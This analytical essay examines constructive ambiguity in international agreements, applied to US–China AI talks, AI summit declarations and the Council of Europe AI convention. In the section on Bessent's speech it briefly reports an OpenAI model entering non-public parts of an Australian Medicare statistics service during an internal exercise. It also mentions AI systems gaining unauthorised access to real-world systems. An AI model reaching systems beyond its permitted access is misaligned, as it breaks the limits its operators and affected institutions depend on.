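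Governments may also sign a vague agreement because they expect that nobody will ever decide what its terms mean, so each can carry on as before and take credit for a deal. *Deflective Cooperation*, a study of Cold War talks on conventional arms, explains some weak institutions as a way for states to save face when they are under pressure to create an institution but disagree about whether it is worth having.

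Wording can also determine whether a deal survives domestic opposition. In the last hours of the Paris climate talks in December 2015, American officials noticed that the text said developed countries "shall" take the lead in cutting emissions. They insisted on "should", because a new legal duty might have forced President Obama to seek approval from a hostile Senate.

The United States and China have left terms vague with each other before. In the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, the United States "acknowledges" that Chinese people on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintain that there is one China, but does not say that it agrees. When the two countries established diplomatic relations in 1979, the Chinese text of their communiqué used a verb usually translated as "recognise" where the English text had "acknowledges". Each government could defend its own version to its own public. The arrangement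 has lasted for decades, although the two governments still argue about what Washington promised.

Vagueness is easier to justify when the technology is changing, because a precise definition may soon be out of date. But a vague term also leaves options open to the other side. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 dealt with future defences "based on other physical principles" only in a short agreed statement. In 1985 the Reagan administration decided that this statement allowed it to develop and test space-based lasers, which most people had thought the treaty banned. The dispute lasted until the Clinton administration returned to the older reading in 1993.

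Proposing a definition can also reveal what a government is least willing to accept. If Washington proposed that the theft of a model should trigger a warning but a brief intrusion should not, Beijing would learn which losses Washington minds most.

### Vague wording, silence and unwritten agreement

Besides using vague wording, negotiators can leave a matter open by omitting it from the text or by agreeing on it orally and writing nothing down.

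A vague term gives the parties a text to argue about. If two governments promise to report "incidents", one can complain that the other failed to report something. If the text doesn't cover what happens after a report, neither can cite a promise about it. An unwritten agreement is weaker still in one respect, because the parties may later disagree about whether they made a promise at all.

Governments sometimes keep unwritten promises. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Robert Kennedy privately assured the Soviet ambassador that American missiles would leave Turkey, and they were gone by the following April. But in February 1990, US Secretary of State James Baker assured the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, that NATO would not expand eastward. The assurance was never written into a treaty, and Russia and Western governments still dispute what it meant. Kennedy's promise concerned one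 visible act that his brother's government could complete within months. A promise about how armed forces will use AI has no end date, and the next president would inherit it without a written text.

### Whether flexible wording changes what states do

The effect of vague wording is hard to measure because negotiators usually save it for the duties that states least want to perform. If a state then fails to perform one of these duties, the reason may be that the wording was vague or that the duty was too burdensome.

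Linos and Pegram (2016), in *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements*, avoided this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a non-binding text on how countries should design national human rights institutions. A handful of practitioners drafted it over a couple of days in 1991, and governments adopted it at the UN in 1993 without weakening it. The usual bargaining therefore did not determine which of its terms were firm (an institution "shall" have some power) and which were flexible (it "may").

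Linos and Pegram checked 22 such safeguards in 107 countries. They report in Good Authority, a political science website, that a firm recommendation raised the probability that a country would adopt a safeguard from 55 to 74 per cent. For a flexible recommendation, the probability stayed the same or fell. One of the firm terms gives the institution a mandate to advise on legislation. Of the institutions founded before the Paris Principles, 63 per cent had this mandate, compared with 79 per cent of those founded afterwards. This increase could partly reflect a general trend, so they also ran statistical models designed to rule out more alternative explanations.

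They also give Chile as an example of how a government can use a flexible term. Chile's institution can't hear complaints from individuals, which is unusual in Latin America. The minister who introduced the law defended the omission by arguing that this power was not indispensable under the Paris Principles. Democracies and authoritarian states both followed the firm terms closely, but authoritarian states either ignored the flexible ones or did less about them than they otherwise would have.

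The finding does not transfer directly to the AI talks. The flexible terms in the Paris Principles are options that a state may decline, whereas the US–China texts make fairly firm promises using nouns that nobody has defined. A human rights institution also gives no rival a military advantage. Still, it is easy to imagine a government that has kept quiet about an accident making the Chilean minister's argument. The study also found that firm terms changed behaviour in a non-binding text, which weakens a common excuse for vagueness, that precise wording is pointless without a binding treaty.

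### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government-to-government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They issued no joint statement, but each government published its own summary of the meeting. Both summaries said that AI brings opportunities and risks. The American summary added that the US delegation had raised concerns about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese summary said that China had objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. Neither listed a risk that the two governments had agreed to reduce. R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China*, a commentary from a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that Beijing limited what the two sides could discuss by sending foreign-ministry diplomats instead of technical experts to the talks of that period.

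In Lima on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments' summaries included the point. It is the clearest commitment from the talks, because everyone can tell whether a weapon is nuclear, but it does not define "control". A president with only a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning, using a list of targets the system also produced, would still formally be in control. Little further cooperation followed over the next year and a half, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

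### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the visit covers aircraft, beef, poultry and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI. The news about AI came from officials' spoken remarks. Bessent told CNBC during the visit that the two countries would set up a "protocol", in particular to keep advanced models away from non-state actors. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said the leaders had agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI.

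A protocol usually sets out a procedure, while a dialogue only requires people to meet. Guo also described a much broader purpose than Bessent did, including the "common well-being of the international community". The omission from the fact sheet may mean little, since the White House wrote it to advertise gains for American workers, farmers and industry. But anyone who wanted to hold Washington to a protocol could cite only a television interview.

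Beijing had its own reasons to keep the subject broad. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute writes that Chinese officials first suspected Americans were hyping Anthropic's Mythos model. They then worried that American companies would build powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. This gave Beijing an incentive to support shared practices on misuse and crisis communication. But it also sees AI agents as a chance to leap ahead of the United States, so it has little reason to want a rule that would slow them down.

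The proposal became more specific on 20 September, when Bessent met Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security, according to ABC News' *Bessent* (2026). The Chinese state news agency Xinhua reported only that the two had discussed issues "relating to AI". Its account, published by China Daily as *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), mentioned AI in the headline but described only the discussions of economic and trade issues as "candid, in-depth and constructive". China had not yet accepted the proposal, and because it had said so little, it could still refuse without appearing to retreat.

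It accepted within the week. Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the White House published its fact sheet late on the last night. The two governments' accounts are closer to each other than those in any of the earlier pairs.

| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence", or SI, which it says both leaders agreed to use | "Artificial intelligence", or AI |
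| Forum | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November |
| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Definition of an incident | None | None |
| Who staffs the channel | Not stated | Not stated |
| What follows an alert | Not stated | Not stated |

The difference in names could matter. Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human, and no such system has caused an incident. If American officials ever wanted to avoid reporting an accident with an ordinary model, they could argue that the term doesn't cover it. For now, Trump uses the word for AI in general, so the two texts probably mean the same thing.

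The missing definition is a bigger problem. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at once that it was unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. A few days later, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wanted to limit the dialogue as well. Kratsios wrote that it "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". The vague text allowed him to support the agreement while rejecting most of what a Chinese diplomat might hope to build on it.

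At the same summit, the two sides also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Those communications already have named institutions at each end, which shows that governments can be precise about a channel when they want to. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, a proposal that predates the September agreement, notes that the countries have a Beijing–Washington hotline and a Defense Telephone Link. It argues that an AI accident needs a separate channel because officials would have to reach technically knowledgeable counterparts quickly, under protocols agreed in advance. Its examples are a malfunctioning autonomous system, non-state groups stealing and spreading model weights, and a compromised system attacking infrastructure in several countries.

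### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

Bessent gave more detail about the American position on 10 November, in a speech to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said either government should be able to notify the other swiftly of a serious incident involving its models. He also expected an exchange on "keeping human judgment firmly in command", in addition to the exchange on testing methods, The Straits Times reported. China's public summary did not include those items, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

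Bessent's wording slightly narrowed what counts as an incident. In September it could have been anything that involved AI, but his version requires it to be "serious" and to involve the reporting government's own models. That would leave out an attack in which criminals in one country used a model from the other, unless the country that built the model was also expected to report it. The speech did not cover staffing or what happens after an alert.

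Vague terms could lead the two governments to judge the same accident differently. OpenAI disclosed that during an internal exercise in June 2026 one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. It found no evidence that the model had reached any patient's records. If the same model had entered a Chinese government statistics service, American officials could reasonably have decided that this was neither serious nor a threat to national security, and said nothing. Chinese officials who found an American agent on a government server could just as reasonably have suspected an attack, and American silence would have strengthened their suspicion.

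Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), which follows Xinhua's account, reported that Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. The article did not mention military decisions. NDTV's *Xi Jinping Leans On Trump As China Seeks To Contain Chip War* reported that, according to the Chinese readout, the two sides pledged greater cooperation on AI, and that the United States had not yet published its own account.

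The military understanding comes from Bessent's interview with CNBC the next day. Xi's remark in Shenzhen about human control is weak evidence that he agreed to anything new, let alone to a limit on his armed forces, because he had already used the phrase at the White House in September, as the headline of The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) shows. After Lima, by contrast, both governments put the nuclear point in writing.

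Bessent also gave three descriptions of the understanding, which The Straits Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Two hypothetical cases show how much the descriptions differ. In one, a drone selects and attacks a single vehicle without human approval. In the other, a general orders a large offensive and an AI system then chooses every target.

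| Bessent's wording | The single drone attack | The offensive |
|---|---|---|
| Humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions" | Allowed, unless one vehicle is "major" | Forbidden |
| No major operation "should be launched without a human being involved" | Allowed, unless one vehicle is "major" | Allowed, because a human launched it |

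Arms-control negotiators have had trouble with a vague adjective before. The American–Soviet interim agreement of 1972 prohibited both sides from converting launchers for light missiles to hold "heavy" ones, but they could not agree on what "heavy" meant. The American delegation announced its own definition, which the Soviet side did not accept. The Soviet Union then deployed the SS-19, a missile much larger than the one it replaced. Many Americans felt deceived, but the Soviet Union had not violated any definition it had accepted. SALT II defined a heavy missile in 1979 and set the limit at the size of the SS-19.

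Both armed forces would have reason to read "major" narrowly. On 30 September Pete Hegseth, who heads the US military department, announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to help it decide faster than its adversaries. He warned that unless governments define which decisions must stay in human hands, commanders under pressure may come to rely on whatever the machine recommends. The US Congress could provide a definition for the United States. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment and accountability in the military use of AI, but neither has passed.

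### "Globalist" rules and "moderate" ones

Trump's statements in Shenzhen seem to conflict. In his APEC speech he rejected "globalist regulation" and "anything to control or stifle" AI, and said the United States would not let it happen, according to Interfax-Ukraine. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) presented the two leaders as far apart. But Trump told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", though not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". On 20 November he told reporters that the two had agreed on some "joint guardrails", though in September he had been reluctant to add any guardrails.

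The statements are compatible if "globalist" means rules that an international body writes and "moderate" means rules that Washington and Beijing choose for themselves. This reading fits the rest of American policy, including Kratsios's warning in September. It would also let Trump make a bilateral deal with China without facing a political penalty at home for breaking a pledge against globalist rules. But "anything to control or stifle" covers nearly every rule, so he could equally cite the speech to reject a specific proposal from Beijing.

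Trump did not say what the joint guardrails were. He may have meant the incident channel and the military understanding. A Chinese negotiator can't tell from these remarks whether the United States would accept, for example, ten mandatory days of testing. Trump may have been vague mainly because he hasn't set a bottom line, not because he is hiding one.

The two presidents expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, but they seem unlikely to agree on a more precise text there. The United States, as host, has asked the G20 not to govern AI, Stan reports. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, says that farm trade is easier to advance than AI and chip controls, and that both sides may want to start with something easy. It is also unclear whether the exchange due in November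 took place as a separate meeting. By 17 November the governments had not announced a date for it, and Global Times' account of Shenzhen does not mention one.

### Talking without signing, or defining the terms

The R Street Institute welcomes the talks but does not want them to produce a formal agreement. Its argument, written before the May summit, draws on two treaties that failed. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships. When Japan pulled out in 1934, the other signatories had spent years planning their navies around limits that Japan no longer accepted. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built a huge weapons programme. R Street expects both problems with AI, because nobody can count a model's capabilities the way inspectors could count a navy's tonnage. It also objects to the Treasury leading the American side, because finance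 officials may produce binding commitments and metrics that look good at a summit but make no technical sense.

These examples are a good argument against signing a limit on AI development that nobody can verify, but a much weaker one against an incident channel, which doesn't limit what anyone builds. R Street itself praises the Cold War hotline between Moscow and Washington as useful communication without arms control. But the hotline was set up by a signed agreement. The memorandum of June 1963 specified the telegraph circuit, its route through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, a radio backup and the equipment at each end. It didn't define the "time of emergency" in which the hotline was to be used.

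Supporters of defined terms worry about misunderstanding. Christopher LaRoche, the researcher who saw a need for incident notification, argues that the two governments have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond. According to The Straits Times, Stephen Wu, founder of the investment fund Carthage Capital, told AFP that the real questions are who sits at each end and whether an incident means a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

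The best argument against a list of reportable incidents is that a government could stay silent about a new kind of accident because it wasn't on the list. Negotiating the list could also take years. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026), suggests starting with "selective sharing" of limited information, some of it already public, before negotiating detailed duties to disclose. At the same event, James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China, said that arms control was the wrong framework at this stage because the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data. But he thought standards, principles and guidelines were realistic, so he does not object to written terms as such.

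Chan's approach of selective sharing may build the habit of talking, but the two sides could end up sharing only what embarrasses neither. Linos and Pegram's results help to explain this risk. A government under little pressure tends to do less of a task when an agreement leaves it optional, and governments prefer not to discuss accidents.

One compromise is to leave the key term undefined but specify how states must report, as the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident does. States adopted it in 1986 after the Chernobyl disaster, and both the United States and China have joined. It requires a state to report an accident whose release of radioactive material could be of "radiological safety significance" to another country, without defining that phrase. But it lists what a notification must contain, such as the time, place and nature of the accident, and requires each state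 to name a point of contact available at all hours. A similar AI text could give a few examples of serious incidents, allow either side to report others, and name the offices that would respond to reports.

Naming the offices matters more than perfecting the threshold. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, the Pentagon asked for a secure call between the two defence ministers, and China declined. Both sides knew what the incident was, so a definition would not have helped, but a duty to answer might have. The text should probably also specify whether the country that receives a warning has to acknowledge it and whether it may publish what it learns, since a government that expects its admissions to be made public will be slow to send a warning.

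The military understanding needs a definition more urgently than the channel does. The channel mainly poses a coordination problem, whereas a limit on autonomous weapons is closer to the prisoner's dilemma. R Street's warning about restraint that nobody can verify fully applies here, although R Street lists consensus on military AI among the goals of the talks. Without a definition, a government could admit exactly what its weapons had done and still claim that it had kept its word. A definition would not solve the verification problem, however, because an outsider can't easily tell whether a human approved a strike.

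## Strict terms with few signatories, or weak terms with many

In a bilateral agreement, the United States and China only have to satisfy each other. When dozens of governments negotiate a single text, they must choose between strict terms that the least willing government won't sign and weaker terms that it will. Political scientists describe this as a trade-off between depth (how much an agreement demands of its members) and breadth (how many members it has).

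### Why good compliance can be a bad sign

In the early 1990s Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argued that states keep most of their treaty promises without any threat of punishment. George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 that this record may only mean that the promises were easy to keep. They measured a treaty's depth by how far states depart from what they would have done without it. Compliance with shallow treaties is high because members barely have to change. States gain more by cheating on a deeper treaty, so it needs stronger punishment to hold. For example, a developer gets a longer head start by secretly skipping a 50-day test than a 10-day one.

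Suppose five states would accept at most 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 days of mandatory testing, and that none would require any testing on its own. A treaty sets one testing period for all members, and a state joins only if it would accept that period.

| Common period | States that join | Testing days a year if each state releases one model | Testing days a year if the least willing state releases eight |
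|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5 | 50 | 120 |
| 20 days | 4 | 80 | 80 |
| 30 days | 3 | 90 | 90 |
| 40 days | 2 | 80 | 80 |
| 50 days | 1 | 50 | 50 |

If every state releases one model a year, a treaty that requires 30 days of testing and has three members produces the most testing. But if the least willing state releases eight models a year and the others still release one each, the weakest treaty produces the most, because that state would stay out of any stricter one, leaving two-thirds of the models uncovered. AI is closer to the second case, since companies in two countries build most frontier models.

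Michael Gilligan argued in 2004 that the trade-off depends on every member accepting the same duty, as the example assumes. If each state could promise its own maximum, all five would join, and the total would be 150 days in the first case and 220 in the second. Adding a reluctant state would then not reduce what the others had promised.

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, gave developing countries that used small amounts of them ten extra years to comply. In 1990, richer members set up a fund to help these countries. Every UN member state eventually joined the protocol.

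Giving countries different duties can also drive some away. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that would limit emissions in rich countries without also committing developing countries to limits in the same period. The Kyoto Protocol, agreed that December, set limits only for rich countries, and the United States never ratified it. A senator could object in the same way to an AI treaty that required 50 days of testing for American companies and 10 for Chinese ones. The example also assumes that a state's limit stays the same whatever its rivals promise, which is unlikely when each day of testing gives a competitor a day's lead. Gilligan's solution should work better for duties that don't create this disadvantage, such as financing evaluation laboratories in poorer countries.

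### Six declarations

Governments have issued four main declarations at the AI summits since 2023, and smaller groups added two open calls in late 2026. None of the six is legally binding.

| Text | Strongest duty | Who signed | Who did not, and the stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Governments cooperate on identifying risks; developers have a strong responsibility to test for safety | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | None of the governments taking part |
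| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | Governments work out thresholds for severe risk | 27 countries and the EU | China took part but did not sign; no public reason |
| Paris, February 2025 | No specific safety duty | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | US: no immediate reason. UK: too little clarity on governance, and too little on national security |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary cooperation on trustworthy AI | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, China and the UK | No leading AI power |
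| Call for Control, September 2026 | Developers test before deployment and admit independent evaluators | 21 countries and the president of the European Commission | US: rejects "globalist" control. China, the UK, France, Japan, India and Russia: no reason reported |
| Paris call, November 2026 | Developers let independent experts evaluate models and build ways to shut them down | 6 countries, 10 companies and 4 civil-society groups | The US, the UK and Japan took part but did not sign; no explicit refusal reported. China did not sign either |

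At Seoul, 16 companies also made promises that went further than the ministers' statement. They agreed to publish safety frameworks, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their own thresholds. The signatories included Google, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu.

The table fits the trade-off only loosely. The Paris and New Delhi summit texts had the weakest terms and attracted the most governments, while the two calls of late 2026 were stricter and attracted fewer. But two leading governments did not join the weak Paris text of 2025 and later joined an equally weak one in New Delhi, so strict terms were not the only thing that put governments off.

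### The Paris statement of 2025

The Élysée's *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), the French presidency's version of the statement, records participants from more than 100 countries. The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) counted 58 countries among the signatories. Other counts are slightly higher, partly because they include organisations such as the African Union Commission. A press copy of the list from the AI Action Summit also lists Estonia twice.

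A draft leaked shortly before the summit, and safety researchers complained that it left out catastrophic risks. The negotiators did not fix this before publication. In the final text, the signatories praised the summits at Bletchley and Seoul but only "note[d]" the companies' voluntary commitments, and the risk they promised to keep addressing was the one to "information integrity". Knott, a New Zealand computer scientist, observed in a set of slides, *Paris AI Summit summary*, that the text contained nothing concrete about AI safety and did not mention the International AI Safety Report, which governments had commissioned at Bletchley. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, complained that it ignored the consensus reached at Bletchley on smarter-than-human systems.

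Britain's objection overlapped with theirs. Its government wanted more "practical clarity on global governance" and more on national security. RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from a London defence institute, treats the refusal as a possible sign that Britain was willing to defend what it had started at Bletchley. This is generous, since Britain offered no stricter text of its own. The United States gave no immediate reason, according to Reuters' *US, Britain have not signed Paris AI summit declaration*, but Vance's warning at the summit about excessive regulation suggests one. If the United States refused because the text leaned towards regulation, making it stricter would have made Britain more likely to sign but the United States less likely.

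### The two calls of late 2026

Finnish President Alexander Stubb and Norwegian Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre launched "A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" on 21 September 2026. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they ask developers for mandatory testing before deployment and enough access for independent evaluators to assess the risks. They ask governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to "explore" an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds, which the call does not specify.

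Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission as backers of the joint statement on frontier AI. Early reports gave 20 countries, and the statement remained open to others. Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at the launch, as Lianhe Zaobao reported in *20多国发联合声明 吁对前沿AI设具约束力安全措施*, and so were the United States and China. The next day Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Karadeglija (2026), in *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*.

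By Downs, Rocke and Barsoom's measure, the September call is shallow for most of its signatories, although it looks like the strictest of the six texts. Norway and Kenya have no frontier company that would have to delay a product, so they were mainly asking other countries' companies to change. Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, presented his signature as a way to build common ground (The Straits Times, *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control*). A wide coalition without frontier companies can put political pressure on the United States, but it cannot test an American model unless the developer cooperates or wants to sell in the coalition's markets.

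The Paris call of 9 November was an attempt to involve the developers themselves. President Macron gathered about 50 participants, some by video, including the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and Bessent for the United States. None of these four governments joined Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway in signing. According to dpa-AFX's *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, no EU officials were on the list of participants.

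Press reports differ on how many companies signed because some give the number that attended the meeting. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which follows the Élysée's communiqué, says executives of seven companies took part. The Canadian prime minister's office listed ten signatories, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* (2026): Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia. BetaKit, a Canadian technology site, also reports ten and notes that Google and Meta are not among them.

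The companies agreed to publish their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, make it easier for qualified independent experts to evaluate the models, and build mechanisms for interrupting them. The signatories also want a public repository of non-sensitive evaluation results. Governments plan confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm, including cross-border harm.

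These duties are firmer than those in any earlier summit declaration, but OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral had already accepted similar ones by joining the EU's code of practice, which covers outside evaluation and incident reporting. The call would therefore change these companies' behaviour mainly where it goes beyond the code, for example through the repository. According to Libnanews (2026), the communiqué gives no timetable for carrying out the duties and no penalties for ignoring them. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, criticised the call for lacking enforcement power.

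The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to put AI near the top of the agenda when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported closer technical exchanges but stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models. Her position resembles Gilligan's proposal, although it would be of little use if some states hardly monitored models at all.

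CeSIA had already campaigned for a stricter and broader agreement. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* of September 2025 asked governments to agree on limits that AI must never cross, and more than 300 prominent figures and 90 organisations signed it. In its press release for the call, CeSIA (2025) argued that only an international agreement could ensure safe AI. Private supporters can sign such a text without having to carry it out, so the number of signatories is weak evidence of how many governments would accept the limits.

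### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, faced the same choice when it wrote the first AI treaty. Its committee on AI began work in 2022. The United States, Canada, Japan and Israel took part as non-members, which raised the prospect of a treaty that reached well beyond Europe.

Negotiators disagreed most over whether the convention should bind private companies. The European Commission wanted to include them, as the EU's AI Act would. The United States, with support from Britain, Canada and Japan, preferred a treaty that covered governments' use of AI and let states choose whether to extend it to companies. An American administration had good reason to avoid a duty to regulate companies, because fulfilling it would probably have required Congress to act.

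| Version | What it required for private companies |
|---|---|
| Draft published in early 2023 | The convention applied to AI activities whether a public or a private body carried them out |
| Draft of December 2023 | Alternative versions side by side, ranging from full coverage to coverage only where a state chose it |
| Final text, May 2024 | Full coverage of companies acting for public authorities; for all others, each state chooses how to address the risks |

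In January 2023 the committee gave the drafting to a group of states that excluded the civil-society organisations taking part as observers. The news site Euractiv reported that the United States had asked for this because it did not want to reveal its negotiating positions to outsiders. The organisations could still attend the full committee's meetings and comment on published drafts, but could no longer hear states trade one clause for another. In early 2024 many of them signed open letters against exempting companies.

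The final compromise is in Article 3. Each state must apply the convention to its public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. It must also "address" the risks from other companies in a way that fits the convention's purpose. The state must formally declare whether it will do this by applying the convention's principles and duties to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". It can change its declaration at any time.

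Commentators often call this an opt-in clause, which is accurate for the full set of duties. A state that doesn't opt in still has to do something about private companies, but the text sets no minimum. The phrase "appropriate measures" is constructive ambiguity, as voluntary guidelines might satisfy one government and not another. Article 3 also leaves out national defence, lets states exempt activities that protect national security, and excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing them could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Much of what worries frontier researchers happens at that stage.

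Gilligan's theory predicts that such a clause will attract reluctant states, and it did. The United States, Britain, Israel and the EU all signed the convention on 5 September 2024, the day it opened for signature. Canada followed on 11 February 2025, according to BetaKit's *Canada looks to strike balance between AI innovation and regulation*. Britain refused to sign the non-binding Paris summit statement that same day, although five months earlier it had signed the binding convention, which let it choose its own approach to companies.

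Signing the convention does not make a state a party to it. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, before it enters into force. By late 2025, 16 states and the EU had signed and none had ratified. The EU planned to carry out the convention through its AI Act, so joining would require little new EU regulation. The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump is unlikely to seek ratification.

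The Europeans may therefore have weakened the treaty to win over a country that will never join it. Any concession made to attract more signatories carries this risk, because the reluctant state gets the weaker text during drafting and the others learn only later whether it will ratify. The Europeans could have protected themselves by offering the weaker terms only to states that ratified by a certain date. Still, it is hard to know what they lost, since without the compromise the United States would probably have stayed out from the start, and some European states might also have disliked a stricter text.

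### A first step or a substitute?

Supporters of weak texts argue that governments need to agree on something easy before they can agree on something hard. The ozone treaties are their best example. The Vienna Convention of 1985 contained hardly any specific duties beyond cooperation on research. Two years later the Montreal Protocol required members to halve their use of the main chemicals, and in 1990 members agreed to phase those chemicals out.

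The AI summits began in the same way. At Bletchley, governments recognised a "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. Six months later in Seoul, ministers were discussing thresholds for severe risk, and companies had promised to stop at thresholds they set themselves. If the summits had continued on this course, Paris would have produced an agreed threshold or a way to check whether the companies had kept their promises.

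The language of the summit agreements became weaker over time. By the New Delhi summit, governments were endorsing voluntary measures led by industry, and the companies' new promises concerned data on how people use AI and tests in more languages. The Logic, a Canadian business publication, noted that Seoul and Paris had also dropped the word "safety" from the summit's name after Bletchley, although European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen still called Paris "the third summit on AI safety". France and India had their own reasons to shift the focus away from safety. Macron, for example, used the Paris summit to promote France as a place to build data centres.

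The demands became stricter again in September 2026, when Stubb and Støre issued their call two months after the attack on Hugging Face, citing AI systems that had gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. This was not because the summits had gradually prepared governments for stricter demands. Neither Finland nor Norway had signed the Bletchley Declaration, and signing it evidently did not commit governments to stricter terms later. At least ten of Bletchley's 28 countries signed the September call, including Germany, Australia and Kenya, but the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India did not.

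One useful result of the early summits is the international network of AI institutes that governments began to plan at Seoul, which the signatories of the November call want to build on. Personal contacts may also have helped. The heads of Cohere, Mistral, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia all attended the G7 meeting in Evian in June, according to SecurityWeek, and all six companies signed in November. Meta's chief AI officer also attended, but Meta did not sign.

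The Seoul promises had their clearest effect through domestic law. They gave companies a reason to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 later made such frameworks compulsory for large developers. Legislators could more easily require a document that leading companies already produced than a new one. This supports the first-step argument, although a state legislature took the second step, not another summit. The law requires less than the boldest Seoul promise, since a developer can comply without agreeing to stop at a threshold set by a government.

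The opposite claim, that weak texts replace strict ones, is harder to test because it requires evidence that governments would otherwise have agreed to more. The White House accord of 29 September 2026 may be an example, since Trump and six technology executives signed it eight days after the call for mandatory testing. An AFP report in The Standard describes a text of under 400 words with internal controls and an outside auditor but no stated way to hold companies liable. Elon Musk, who signed it, said the executives had essentially agreed to "grading each other's homework".

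Trump had rejected international control before he signed the accord, so the accord probably did not displace an international rule that he would otherwise have accepted. It could still weaken support for a domestic law if members of Congress treated the problem as solved. However, the accord's last paragraph suggests that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time.

In November, AI100, a long-running study based at Stanford University, assessed the whole series more critically. According to Kommersant's *Пятилетний цикл переговоров по безопасности ИИ не принес прогресса* (2026), which relies on a Japanese newspaper's account, the AI100 report found that the declarations had no legal force and no effect on norms, and that attention had moved from safety to economic benefits. The report is right about legal force and the shift to economic benefits, but its claim that the declarations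 had no effect on norms goes too far, given what happened to the Seoul frameworks.

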